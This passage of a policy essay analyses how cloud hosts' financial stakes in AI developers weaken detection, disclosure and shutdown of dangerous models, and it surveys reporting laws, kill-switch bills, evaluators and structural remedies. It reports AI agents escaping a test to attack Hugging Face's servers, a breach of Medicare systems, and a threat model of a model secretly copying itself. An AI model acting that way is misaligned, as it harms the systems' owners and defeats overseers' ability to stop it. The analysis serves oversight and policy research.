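Two smaller biases remain. A host may be reluctant to warn others about weights stolen from its own data centre, because that would mean admitting to a security failure. It may also exaggerate the danger of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because they compete with the models that hyperscalers own or invest in. Stokel-Walker (2026) observes in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that the large American labs have been raising the alarm about AI while losing ground commercially to cheaper open-weight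 models from China. The labs' investors could benefit from the same warnings. But hyperscalers also sell access to open-weight models, as Epoch AI points out, so they would lose some sales if governments restricted those models. Neither bias gives a host much reason to leave a dangerous model running.

### One model on four hosts

Claude and GPT models each run on several clouds, which helps some parts of defence and hurts others. Suppose a model runs on four hosts, and each host has an independent 50% chance of noticing when the model misbehaves. The chance that at least one notices is then about 94% (1 − 0.5⁴).

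Now suppose that all four hosts must act within a day to stop the model, because any copy left running could spread again. If each host acts 90% of the time, all four do so 66% of the time (0.9⁴). If two of them have a stake and act only 60% of the time, the figure drops to 29% (0.9² × 0.6²). A single host with no stake would notice only 50% of the time, but after a warning it would complete the shutdown 90% of the time. Extra hosts therefore make detection more likely but a complete shutdown after a warning less likely.

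A host that notices a problem helps the others only if it tells them. If hosts always share what they find, the chance that at least one notices and all four then stop the model is 62% when no host has a stake and 27% when two do. If the two hosts with a stake keep their findings to themselves, the chance falls from 27% to 22%. If no host ever tells another, each has to find the problem itself, and even four hosts without a stake would all stop the model only 4% of the time. In this example, a complete lack of sharing lowers the chance of stopping the model far more than hesitating to shut it down does.

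The result also depends on the kind of danger. Some faults, such as occasionally deleting customers' files, do harm in proportion to how much the model is used, so stopping the model on three of four hosts prevents about three quarters of the harm. On average, the hosts would stop 90% of the copies if none had a stake and 75% if two did. For these faults, the conflict removes a sixth of the protection, compared with more than half when a single surviving copy is enough to cause a disaster.

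The analysis so far assumes that the hosts decide independently, which they would not. The next table compares independence with the opposite extreme, in which shared causes lead the hosts to notice and act in the same cases as often as their individual probabilities allow.

| Outcome | Independent hosts | Fully correlated hosts |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of the four notices | 94% | 50% |
| All four act, none with a stake | 66% | 90% |
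| All four act, two with a stake | 29% | 60% |
| Nobody acts, two with a stake | 0.2% | 10% |

Detection is worse when hosts tend to miss the same things, because four hosts with the same blind spot are no better than one. Rented clusters are probably close to this case, since every host sees power use and network traffic but not what the model writes. When customers reach models through the hosts' own platforms, the hosts keep different records, so their chances of detection should be more independent.

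Hosts tend to act together or not at all, which makes a complete shutdown more likely. In June, AWS, Google and Microsoft's GitHub all dropped Fable after one government order and one decision by Anthropic. A single host could have a similar effect by publicly stopping a model, because the others would have to explain to their customers why they were still running it. A quiet shutdown wouldn't put that pressure on them.

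But hosts with the same motives can also fail together. If they all own shares in the same developer, each may wait for another to disclose bad news about it.

### What cross-holdings change

All four of Anthropic's large hosts have a stake in how it fares, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft own part of it and SpaceX competes with it. OpenAI is slightly better placed. Epoch AI lists Oracle and CoreWeave among its main suppliers, along with Microsoft, and neither Oracle nor CoreWeave is known to own a large part of OpenAI, though both depend on the rent it pays.

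If each hyperscaler had invested in only one developer, every frontier model would have some large hosts with no stake to protect. In the four-host example, each host that acquires a stake cuts the chance of a complete shutdown by a third, from 66% when none has one to 44%, 29%, 19% and then 13% when all four do.

A small stake probably matters much less than these figures imply. At Anthropic's offer price, a 1.3% stake would be worth about $20 billion, and a 10% fall in the shares would cost its owner $2 billion. Microsoft could easily absorb that loss, so the 60% figure is probably too pessimistic for its treatment of Claude, though perhaps not for Amazon's.

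Cross-holdings also leave fewer rivals who might report a problem. Microsoft sells models that compete with Claude and owns about a quarter of OpenAI, so it would gain more from exposing a fault in Claude if it didn't also own shares in Anthropic. Owning shares in both developers also gives it more to lose from any scandal that frightens customers away from AI altogether.

Matt Garman, who runs AWS, has defended investing in both Anthropic and OpenAI. According to TechCrunch's *AWS boss explains why investing billions in both Anthropic and OpenAI*, he argued that AWS has long had a culture of competing with its partners. This is a reasonable answer to a developer worried that Amazon will favour a rival, but it is less reassuring to someone worried that Amazon will go easy on both companies.

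### Could something else make up for the conflict?

Optimists can reply that owners know their models best and can act fastest. In the example, a host with no stake that notices half of all problems and acts on 90% of those stops 45% of them. A host with a stake that acts on only 60% of the problems it notices would stop just as many if it noticed 75%. Google can inspect everything about Gemini, while a company that only rents out a cluster might notice one problem in ten, so an integrated provider could easily be the better defender.

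Owners also sometimes accept drawbacks to get that knowledge. Anthropic says that its 30-day retention of Fable data "carries real costs for us with customers". But owners have not always acted on what they know. OpenAI's staff had good evidence of misbehaviour on 27 June and let the test continue. Knowing more about a model also doesn't make its owner tell anyone else, and the four-host example depends heavily on whether it does.

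Another reply is that companies fear for their reputations. A cloud provider that hid a dangerous fault would lose customers if they found out, and banks before 1933 seem to have behaved well partly for this reason. But reputation can also discourage disclosure. After Jassy reported Fable's weakness, an Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that employees were joking that their company had "snitched" on Anthropic. That was only a joke, but Amazon wants other developers to trust it with their models, and some of them may have seen the report the same way. Customers who value candour can reward it only if they know there was something to disclose.

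Rivals and victims may expose a problem that the host conceals. Hugging Face noticed OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did, and several companies besides Amazon called officials about Fable. Their reports are probably the best protection against a model that attacks other people's computers or that anyone can buy and test. However, victims usually notice an attack only after it has begun. A model that quietly copies itself inside its developer's own cluster has no victims yet, and competitors cannot test it.

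Governments can also force a company to act, as the Fable case shows, and a host's financial motives matter much less under that kind of pressure. Officials first spent hours asking Anthropic to pull Fable voluntarily, without success, according to Axios. The government then issued an order threatening civil and criminal penalties, and Anthropic withdrew both models within five hours of receiving it. Around the same time, officials asked OpenAI to restrict its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

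The order's legal basis is uncertain. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, called it "on very shaky legal ground" because Congress wrote the export rules for other purposes, and courts have treated published code as protected speech. A company with more to lose, or with better standing in the courts than at the White House, might have refused and sued. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a fair process set out in law.

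Slow response is a problem even when the company obeys. About a day passed between Amazon's call to officials and Fable's withdrawal, whereas OpenAI's agents had spread through Hugging Face's servers in less than 13 hours.

Officials also have to find out that something is wrong. Anthropic had told the government several times that it was about to release Fable, and nobody objected. The National Security Agency had reportedly been pressing for emergency controls before the release, but the order came only after Amazon and the other companies called. Those companies could test Fable because it was a public product. If a model were still in training on a rented cluster, the government would have to rely on the developer or the host to report a problem, and both might lose money by doing so.

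## Which rules, contracts or ownership structures would reduce the conflict?

Almost every AI safety law so far places its duties on the company that trained the model. Google has to report a serious incident involving Gemini, but these laws do not require Amazon to report one involving Claude, although Amazon sells access to Claude and owns 14.6% of Anthropic. Some remedies would also give duties to companies that host models, while others would involve people who gain nothing from the model or change who owns it.

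### Mandatory incident reporting

An incident-reporting law sets a deadline for reporting serious failures to a public authority. It mainly helps with disclosure, the act that a financial stake discourages most. The European Union, California and New York have passed such laws. Two bipartisan bills introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026 would add federal reporting laws. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would create a national system of reports and audits. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would also let the government order a shutdown.

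| Law | Deadline for reporting | Maximum penalty | Duty on a host that is not the developer | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under its code of practice | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None | In force, with fines possible since August |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | $1 million per violation | None | In force since January |
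| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | None | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | $1 million per violation per day | None | Not passed |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 15 days | $2 million a day | Possibly, if it resells the model | In committee |

The European duty covers the most capable general-purpose models, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is one of them. The duty applies to the "provider", the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. Amazon sells Claude under Anthropic's name, so Anthropic has to report. The American laws have the same effect because they define a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model.

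Cloud companies in Europe have a separate duty under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, to give an early warning within 24 hours of a significant security incident affecting their services. That duty would probably apply if a model broke into AWS's own systems, but it might not if the model secretly ran extra copies of itself on machines Anthropic had rented.

Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury, so California probably could not have demanded a report on the Medicare breach. The FRONTIER Act has no such condition. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, so the company would have had to report it by about 15 August if regulators regarded it as a loss of control. But the report would have gone to the US Commerce Department, and the reporting section does not require the developer to tell the victim.

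The fines are small for companies this large. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million of revenue about every eight minutes. The European maximum, applied to its revenue from January to September, would be about $1 billion, whereas keeping the shutdown quiet saved $14.5 billion in the illustration of Amazon's shutdown decision. These laws probably work less through fines than through lawyers and compliance staff, who do not want to explain to a court why they ignored a deadline.

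A reporting deadline can also discourage developers from looking for incidents. Under the FRONTIER Act, the 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. OpenAI apparently did not know about the Medicare breach for some 55 days, so the 72 hours would not have begun during that time. Arlen and Kraakman described this mixed incentive, in which a company that monitors itself creates evidence against itself. The bill partly counters it by requiring large developers to send the government a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

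Lawmakers could extend the reporting duty to any company that runs a frontier model commercially. AWS promises not to disclose customers' content unless the law requires it, so a legal duty would also remove a contractual obstacle to warning the authorities. Without such a duty, a host can still report voluntarily. California and the FRONTIER Act both provide a way for members of the public to submit reports, but the federal bill requires officials to review developers' reports and only permits them to review the public's.

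The main dispute is over whether the states or the federal government should make the rules. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while other developers have preferred a single national standard to different laws in each state. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from imposing new reporting, transparency and audit duties, and was aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. According to a revised summary in November, the bill would instead keep state laws that protect people better, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that no bill text had followed. Industry, civil society and labour groups had already opposed the June draft from which the bill grew, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

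### Duties on the host

California came close to regulating hosts directly in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required operators of very large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough capacity to train a frontier model, ask whether they planned to train one, and keep records. Operators would also have had to be able to promptly shut down everything a customer was using to train or run such models.

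This would have made a shutdown faster, but the operator would not have had to order one, however dangerous the situation. A host with a conflict of interest could have built and tested the switch but delayed using it. The bill's supporters included Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now hosts Claude. OpenAI, Google and Meta objected to it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53, which he signed a year later, places no duties on cluster operators.

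In January 2024, the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, relying on two executive orders. President Trump revoked one of them, Executive Order 14110, in January 2025. A later White House order cites the other, Executive Order 13984, without noting any revocation, so a legal basis for identity checks seems to survive. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, listed the rule as unfinished as of March 2025, and Commerce does not appear to have completed it since. A draft bill dated January 2026 in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would require similar checks on specified foreign entities that use American data centres to train AI.

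These identity checks would help most against a rogue AI, or a person assisting one, that rents machines from abroad under a false name. They would do almost nothing about the conflict of interest, because Amazon already knows Anthropic's identity. They may also cost small cloud companies more per customer than large ones. Small companies make up most of the membership of i2Coalition, the trade group that wrote *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024).

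The AI Kill Switch Act may go further by accident and impose duties on cloud hosts. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes it as a duty on developers, but the text covers any company that operates a system costing more than $100 million to train, offers it to others through a hosted service, and took in at least $500 million from it the year before. Amazon offers Claude through such a service. The fees Anthropic pays to Amazon, Google and Microsoft for reselling its models rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, so at least one of the three probably passes the revenue test. If so, that host would have to be able to shut Claude down on its platform and report incidents within 15 days of learning of them. A company that only rents Anthropic a cluster would have no duty under the Act because it does not offer Claude to anyone.

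### Government shutdown orders

A government shutdown order takes the decision away from the companies that would lose money by shutting a system down. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to slow down, restrict or shut down a system after determining that a serious incident had occurred. Inspectors would check that the company had complied. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime, and the request would fail if the Secretary did not answer within five days.

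The bill might not have applied to the incident that prompted it. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Broadband Breakfast also points out that the test used a model OpenAI had not released, while the bill covers systems offered to outsiders. The government could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that the environment was no longer controlled once the agents reached the internet. Congress could settle the question by amending the exclusion so that it doesn't cover a model that gets out of its test.

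The fine for defying an emergency order would be up to $20 million a day. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $183 million a day in the third quarter, so a company could in theory pay the fine and still run the model at a profit. The government could also ask a court to intervene. The FRONTIER Act has a lower daily maximum for defying an order, $10 million per violation, but according to Trahan's summary, wilful violations would also be crimes, which executives are likely to take more seriously than a fine.

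The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers would also start earlier, because the Secretary of Commerce could act on an imminent catastrophic risk before any harm happened. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order at an expedited hearing. The bill would make this process the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on those grounds, so Congress would have to reconcile it with Lieu's bill before passing both.

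These safeguards answer the most serious objection, that officials have conflicts of interest too. The administration that ordered Claude Fable 5 offline in June had spent the spring in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. An official who wanted to punish a developer could use safety as a pretext, just as a rival host could.

Another problem is that both bills direct the order at the developer or the company offering the model. If a developer refused, and its model ran on rented clusters, officials would need some other power to make the clusters' owner turn off the machines. Stan, citing Bloomberg, reports a related doubt among experts, who say that large models run across many data centres and that a company may not control all of them. If the law also named the host, the government could order it to shut the model down.

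Neither bill has become law. Lieu wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before its term ends in January. The odds look poor, since *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. In the Senate, John Kennedy proposed leaving the switch with the companies, which would preserve the conflict of interest, and Rand Paul blocked the bill. Stan reports that Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September under which California will work towards its own kill switch for the most advanced models and test it periodically.

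### Outside evaluators

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed federal legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading AI companies, and let the government block risky training. Evaluators inside a developer can see things that the company hosting a rented cluster cannot, including the transcripts of models still in training. They would mainly help detect problems, and would also help disclose them if they could report to the government without the developer's permission.

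David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported. The phrase describes rules that serve the industry they are meant to restrain, often because only large firms can afford to comply. The FRONTIER Act limits that danger by requiring continuous outside verification only from developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, which would exempt start-ups. But evaluators could also be captured if they came to depend on the companies for access, fees or their next job.

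Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor and a developer may not hold any financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make the auditor's fee depend on the findings. Licensed verifiers would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry, describe any limits on their access, and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary. The verifiers would have much stronger rights than the researchers OpenAI invited to study the Hugging Face attack.

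The developer would still choose and pay its verifier, as factories in Gujarat did under the audit system that failed there. Congress could copy the remedies that worked in the Gujarat trial by assigning verifiers at random, paying them from a central fund and re-inspecting without warning. The developer registration fees already in the bill could be one way to fill the fund. The IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that the June draft would also have shielded verifiers from liability, which would have removed one of their reasons to be careful.

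DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) identified Illinois's law as the only one of the three state laws to require third-party audits. The governor was about to sign it at the time.

None of these schemes puts an evaluator inside the host. AWS keeps Claude Fable's outputs for up to 30 days, and outsiders do not know how many of them AWS staff read. An independent reviewer with access to a random sample could find this out without seeing Anthropic's weights or Amazon's other business, but customers would have to accept that the reviewer might read their prompts.

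### Whistleblower protection

Whistleblower protection lets an engineer who finds evidence of a dangerous model report it without being fired. That engineer may have little or no financial stake, even when the employer has one worth $161 billion. The protection helps with disclosure but does little for detection, since someone must already have noticed the problem.

SB 53 protects whistleblowers at frontier developers if their job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. An AWS engineer who repairs servers would probably not qualify. The June draft of the federal bill was broader. According to DLA Piper, it protected employees and contractors who gave information about any violation of federal law related to developing, deploying or operating AI. But a host that fails to act on a warning currently breaks no such law, and the July summary of the FRONTIER Act lists no whistleblower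 section.

European law may offer the best protection for whistleblowers who work at hosts. The EU's whistleblower directive, which now applies to breaches of the AI Act, also protects people who work for a company's suppliers. A host supplies computing power to the developer, so a cloud engineer in Dublin who reported the developer's breach could plausibly claim protection.

### Shutdown triggers agreed in advance

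A host and a developer could agree in advance on events that would require the host to cut off a model, so that nobody has to decide at the time whether an event is serious enough. American stock exchanges have a similar rule, which stops trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close. For a model, the triggers could include its weights leaving the approved machines or more copies running than the developer's records show. An independent third party would check the evidence and send a notice, and the host would have to cut the model off within an hour.

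The companies would choose the threshold before either knew whose share price was about to fall. The developer would also be protected against a hostile host. Musk claims that SpaceX has a right to reclaim its machines. If a third party decided when that right applied, SpaceX could not use it merely because chips were scarce.

It is hard to write a trigger condition that catches real danger without constant false alarms. "Scanning the internal network without permission" would have caught OpenAI's agents on 27 June, when staff let the test continue, but hacking tests often involve scanning. The trigger also has to work, and the automatic stop in OpenAI's September training run failed. The parties would need regular drills, and the third party would need a live connection to monitoring data that most hosts do not have now.

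No law requires such a clause, and no contract between a host and a frontier developer is publicly known to include one. The parties could add one at any time without legislation, much as Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their payment terms in April.

### Separating the cloud from the model business

The most thorough remedy is to forbid a company that runs a large cloud from developing frontier models or owning their developers. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) proposes separations of this kind because a company that controls infrastructure can favour its own products and squeeze rivals. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden, who share some of that concern, have argued that partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers amount to mergers that avoid antitrust review, according to *What Regulators Should Do About The AI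 Industry's Hidden Financial Loop* (Lee, 2026).

American law has precedents. From 1906, Congress barred railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves. A 1956 settlement confined AT&T, which then ran most of the country's telephone network, to telecommunications and forced it to license its patents free of charge. Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, reports that this released more than 7,800 patents, and that economists found a 15% rise in follow-on innovation outside telecommunications. AT&T had also invented the answering machine but kept it off the market for fear of harming its main business, and a company willing to do that might also hide a dangerous fault.

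Separating ownership of compute providers and AI developers would remove the equity motive, but the host would still collect rent from the developer. Under the earlier formula, that rent alone could be enough to keep the host from ever acting. Corrigan recommends more competition among compute providers for other reasons, but it would not clearly reduce the conflict, because a developer could more easily leave a strict host for a lenient one.

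Separation might also take the switch away from the party that can best observe the model. In the earlier example, an owner notices 75% of serious problems and acts on 60% of those, so it stops 45%. If a court split that owner into a developer and an arm's-length host, the developer would presumably notice and act as before. The new host would act on 90% of the problems it noticed, but it might notice only 10% from its bills and chip readings, so it would stop 9%. If the two worked independently, at least one would stop the model in about 50% of cases.

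Splitting the company therefore gains five percentage points in this example and takes an enormous legal effort. The gain is much larger if the developer also has to tell the host about everything it notices. The host could then act on 90% of the 75% of problems the developer notices, or about 68% of all problems. These percentages are guesses, but they illustrate why separation would achieve little without a duty to share information. Any such duty would also have to work despite the developer's temptation to look less carefully once someone else could act on what it found.

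Evidence from banking also weakens the case for separation. Congress separated commercial and investment banking in 1933 to end a conflict of interest, but the commercial banks had generally sold better bonds than the investment banks had. No court or legislature has ordered a company to separate its cloud and model businesses.

### Smaller stakes and internal firewalls

A cap on ownership would be less drastic. If a law limited each host to 5% of any developer it hosts, Amazon's stake in Anthropic would fall from $161 billion to about $55 billion. Under the earlier formula, this would barely change Amazon's threshold for shutting Claude down, which would move from 17% to 18% if Amazon bears a twentieth of the harm and from 14% to 11% if it bears half. The cap would have a larger effect on disclosure, because the amount Amazon could save by concealing a shutdown would fall from $14.5 billion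 to about $5 billion.

Non-voting shares stop Amazon from outvoting Anthropic's directors, but they don't reduce Amazon's financial exposure to a scandal at Anthropic, because they would lose as much value as voting shares.

An internal firewall would let the provider keep its stake but separate the staff who review safety evidence from those who sell cloud services or manage the investment. The reviewers would not report to those staff, and their pay would not depend on cloud sales or the investment. In 2003, ten Wall Street firms paid about $1.4 billion and agreed to separate their analysts from their bankers, after regulators found that analysts had publicly recommended shares they privately thought were bad. Banks in the 1920s that separated lending from bond sales also seem to have got better prices for the bonds they sold.

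A firewall should help keep an engineer's warning from being dismissed in the first few meetings. It helps less with decisions that reach top executives. A decision to stop hosting Claude, for example, would reach Andy Jassy, who is responsible for both Amazon's cloud revenue and its investments. A company could reduce that problem by letting the safety team suspend a model for a day or two on its own authority.

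*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) recommends something similar inside developers, with one team supervising how the company uses its own unreleased models and a separate board overseeing those decisions. It also recommends that developers share information about these models with government agencies and plan with them for emergencies. This matters for hosts because unreleased models run on rented clusters, where hosts see least. But the proposal is voluntary, and the supervisors would still work for the company they supervise.

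### Trustees without a financial interest

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect a majority of the company's board, mainly helps with shutdown, and only at the developer.

Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, doubts that arrangements like this protect the public. Board seats and other formal powers give some control over a start-up, but whoever supplies its money, computing power or knowledge also has influence. Even trustees who want only to benefit society may give in to keep the company from failing. OpenAI's directors faced this pressure in 2023, when Microsoft offered jobs to the whole staff. Weiss also argues that outsiders often know less than the founders, so a board can make a dangerous mistake even without a conflict of interest.

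OpenAI's former cap on investors' returns had a related weakness, because a cap only restrains investors who want profit from their shares. Weiss points out that large technology companies often invest for other reasons, such as early access to a technology or a new market for their own products. Microsoft could earn money from OpenAI through Azure no matter how low the cap was. A cap might even make shareholders less willing to give up income today for safety that pays off later.

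His warning that unusual structures deter investors looks weaker now, at least for the leading firms, since investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion in November with the trust in place. His point about computing power has become stronger, because Anthropic has promised Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX hundreds of billions of dollars. The trustees' power to dismiss directors would not enable them to find another host for Claude within a week.

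The hosts also have no equivalent of the trust. At Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft, only shareholders elect directors, and they would probably resist sharing that power with people who have no financial interest in the company. It might be more realistic to let independent trustees control only the decision to suspend a hosted frontier model.

### Disclosing the conflict itself

The least burdensome remedy is to make hosts disclose how much they stand to lose. Lee proposes that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American listed companies, require cloud providers to report the share of cloud revenue that comes from firms they partly own or lend to, and argues that it could do so under its existing powers. The aim is to show how much of the demand for computing the providers finance themselves, but a safety regulator could also use the figure to decide which hosts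 to watch. Microsoft has already published a similar figure, attributing about 11% of quarterly revenue to its agreements with OpenAI in its filing.

The FRONTIER Act would require developers to name their owners, but it leaves a large gap for publicly traded companies. A private developer would have to name everyone who owns 5% or more, while a publicly traded one would have to name only owners of 50% or more. Anthropic went public in November, so it would not have to name Amazon or Google. OpenAI would have to name Microsoft for as long as it stays private.

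Disclosure may also backfire. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) by asking students to estimate the value of coins in a jar. Each student saw the jar briefly from a distance and received advice from another participant who had examined it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the student's estimate was accurate. Others earned more when it was high, and the researchers told only some of the students about this incentive.

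Advisers who were paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those with a hidden conflict suggested about $20, and those whose conflict the students knew about suggested about $24. Students who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough. Their average estimate was about $18, compared with $17 when the conflict was hidden and $14 when there was none, and they earned less than students who had not been warned. The researchers suggested that some advisers exaggerated to make up for the expected discount, and that others felt free to mislead people who had been warned.

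A host might likewise disclose that it owns 15% of a developer, then feel entitled to describe an incident as favourably as possible and leave readers to correct for the bias. Most readers would not know how much to correct.

The students in the experiment lacked protections that real audiences have. They could not inspect the jar themselves, consult a second adviser or punish a bad one. Bond buyers in the 1920s could refuse to buy, and they seem to have allowed for their banks' conflicts quite well. Disclosure is therefore most useful to a regulator who can demand the logs or send in an evaluator, and it may do more harm than good for people who can only read the host's statement.

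### The remedies compared

The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence above. They apply to a host that owns part of the developer or competes with it.

| Remedy | Detecting | Disclosing | Shutting down | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting by developers | May discourage looking | Helps | No direct effect | In force in the EU and California; New York from January |
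| Incident reporting by hosts | May discourage looking | Helps, and overrides confidentiality terms | No direct effect | Not in any AI law; the Kill Switch Act might cover resellers |
| Customer identification | Helps against disguised customers | Little effect | Little effect | Federal rule proposed in 2024, apparently never finished |
| Required shutdown capability | No effect | No effect | Faster, but the host still decides | Vetoed in California in 2024; federal bill pending |
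| Government shutdown orders | No effect | No effect | Strong, if officials know in time | Two federal bills pending |
| Outside evaluators | Strong at the developer | Strong, if they report directly to government | Indirect | Audits in Illinois law; federal bill pending |
| Whistleblower protection | Little effect | Helps | No direct effect | In force in California and the EU, with gaps for host staff |
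| Triggers held by a third party | Needs better monitoring | Helps | Strong, if the trigger is well chosen | Possible by contract; none publicly known |
| Separating cloud and models | May worsen the host's view | Helps | Helps, but rent remains | Academic proposal |
| Cap on stakes | No effect | Helps | Little effect | No such law |
| Internal firewall | Helps a little | Helps a little | Weak for large customers | Voluntary |
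| Trust-elected board | No effect | Little effect | Helps at the developer only | In place at Anthropic |
| Disclosing the stake | No effect | Helps regulators, may mislead the public | No effect | Partial, through company filings |
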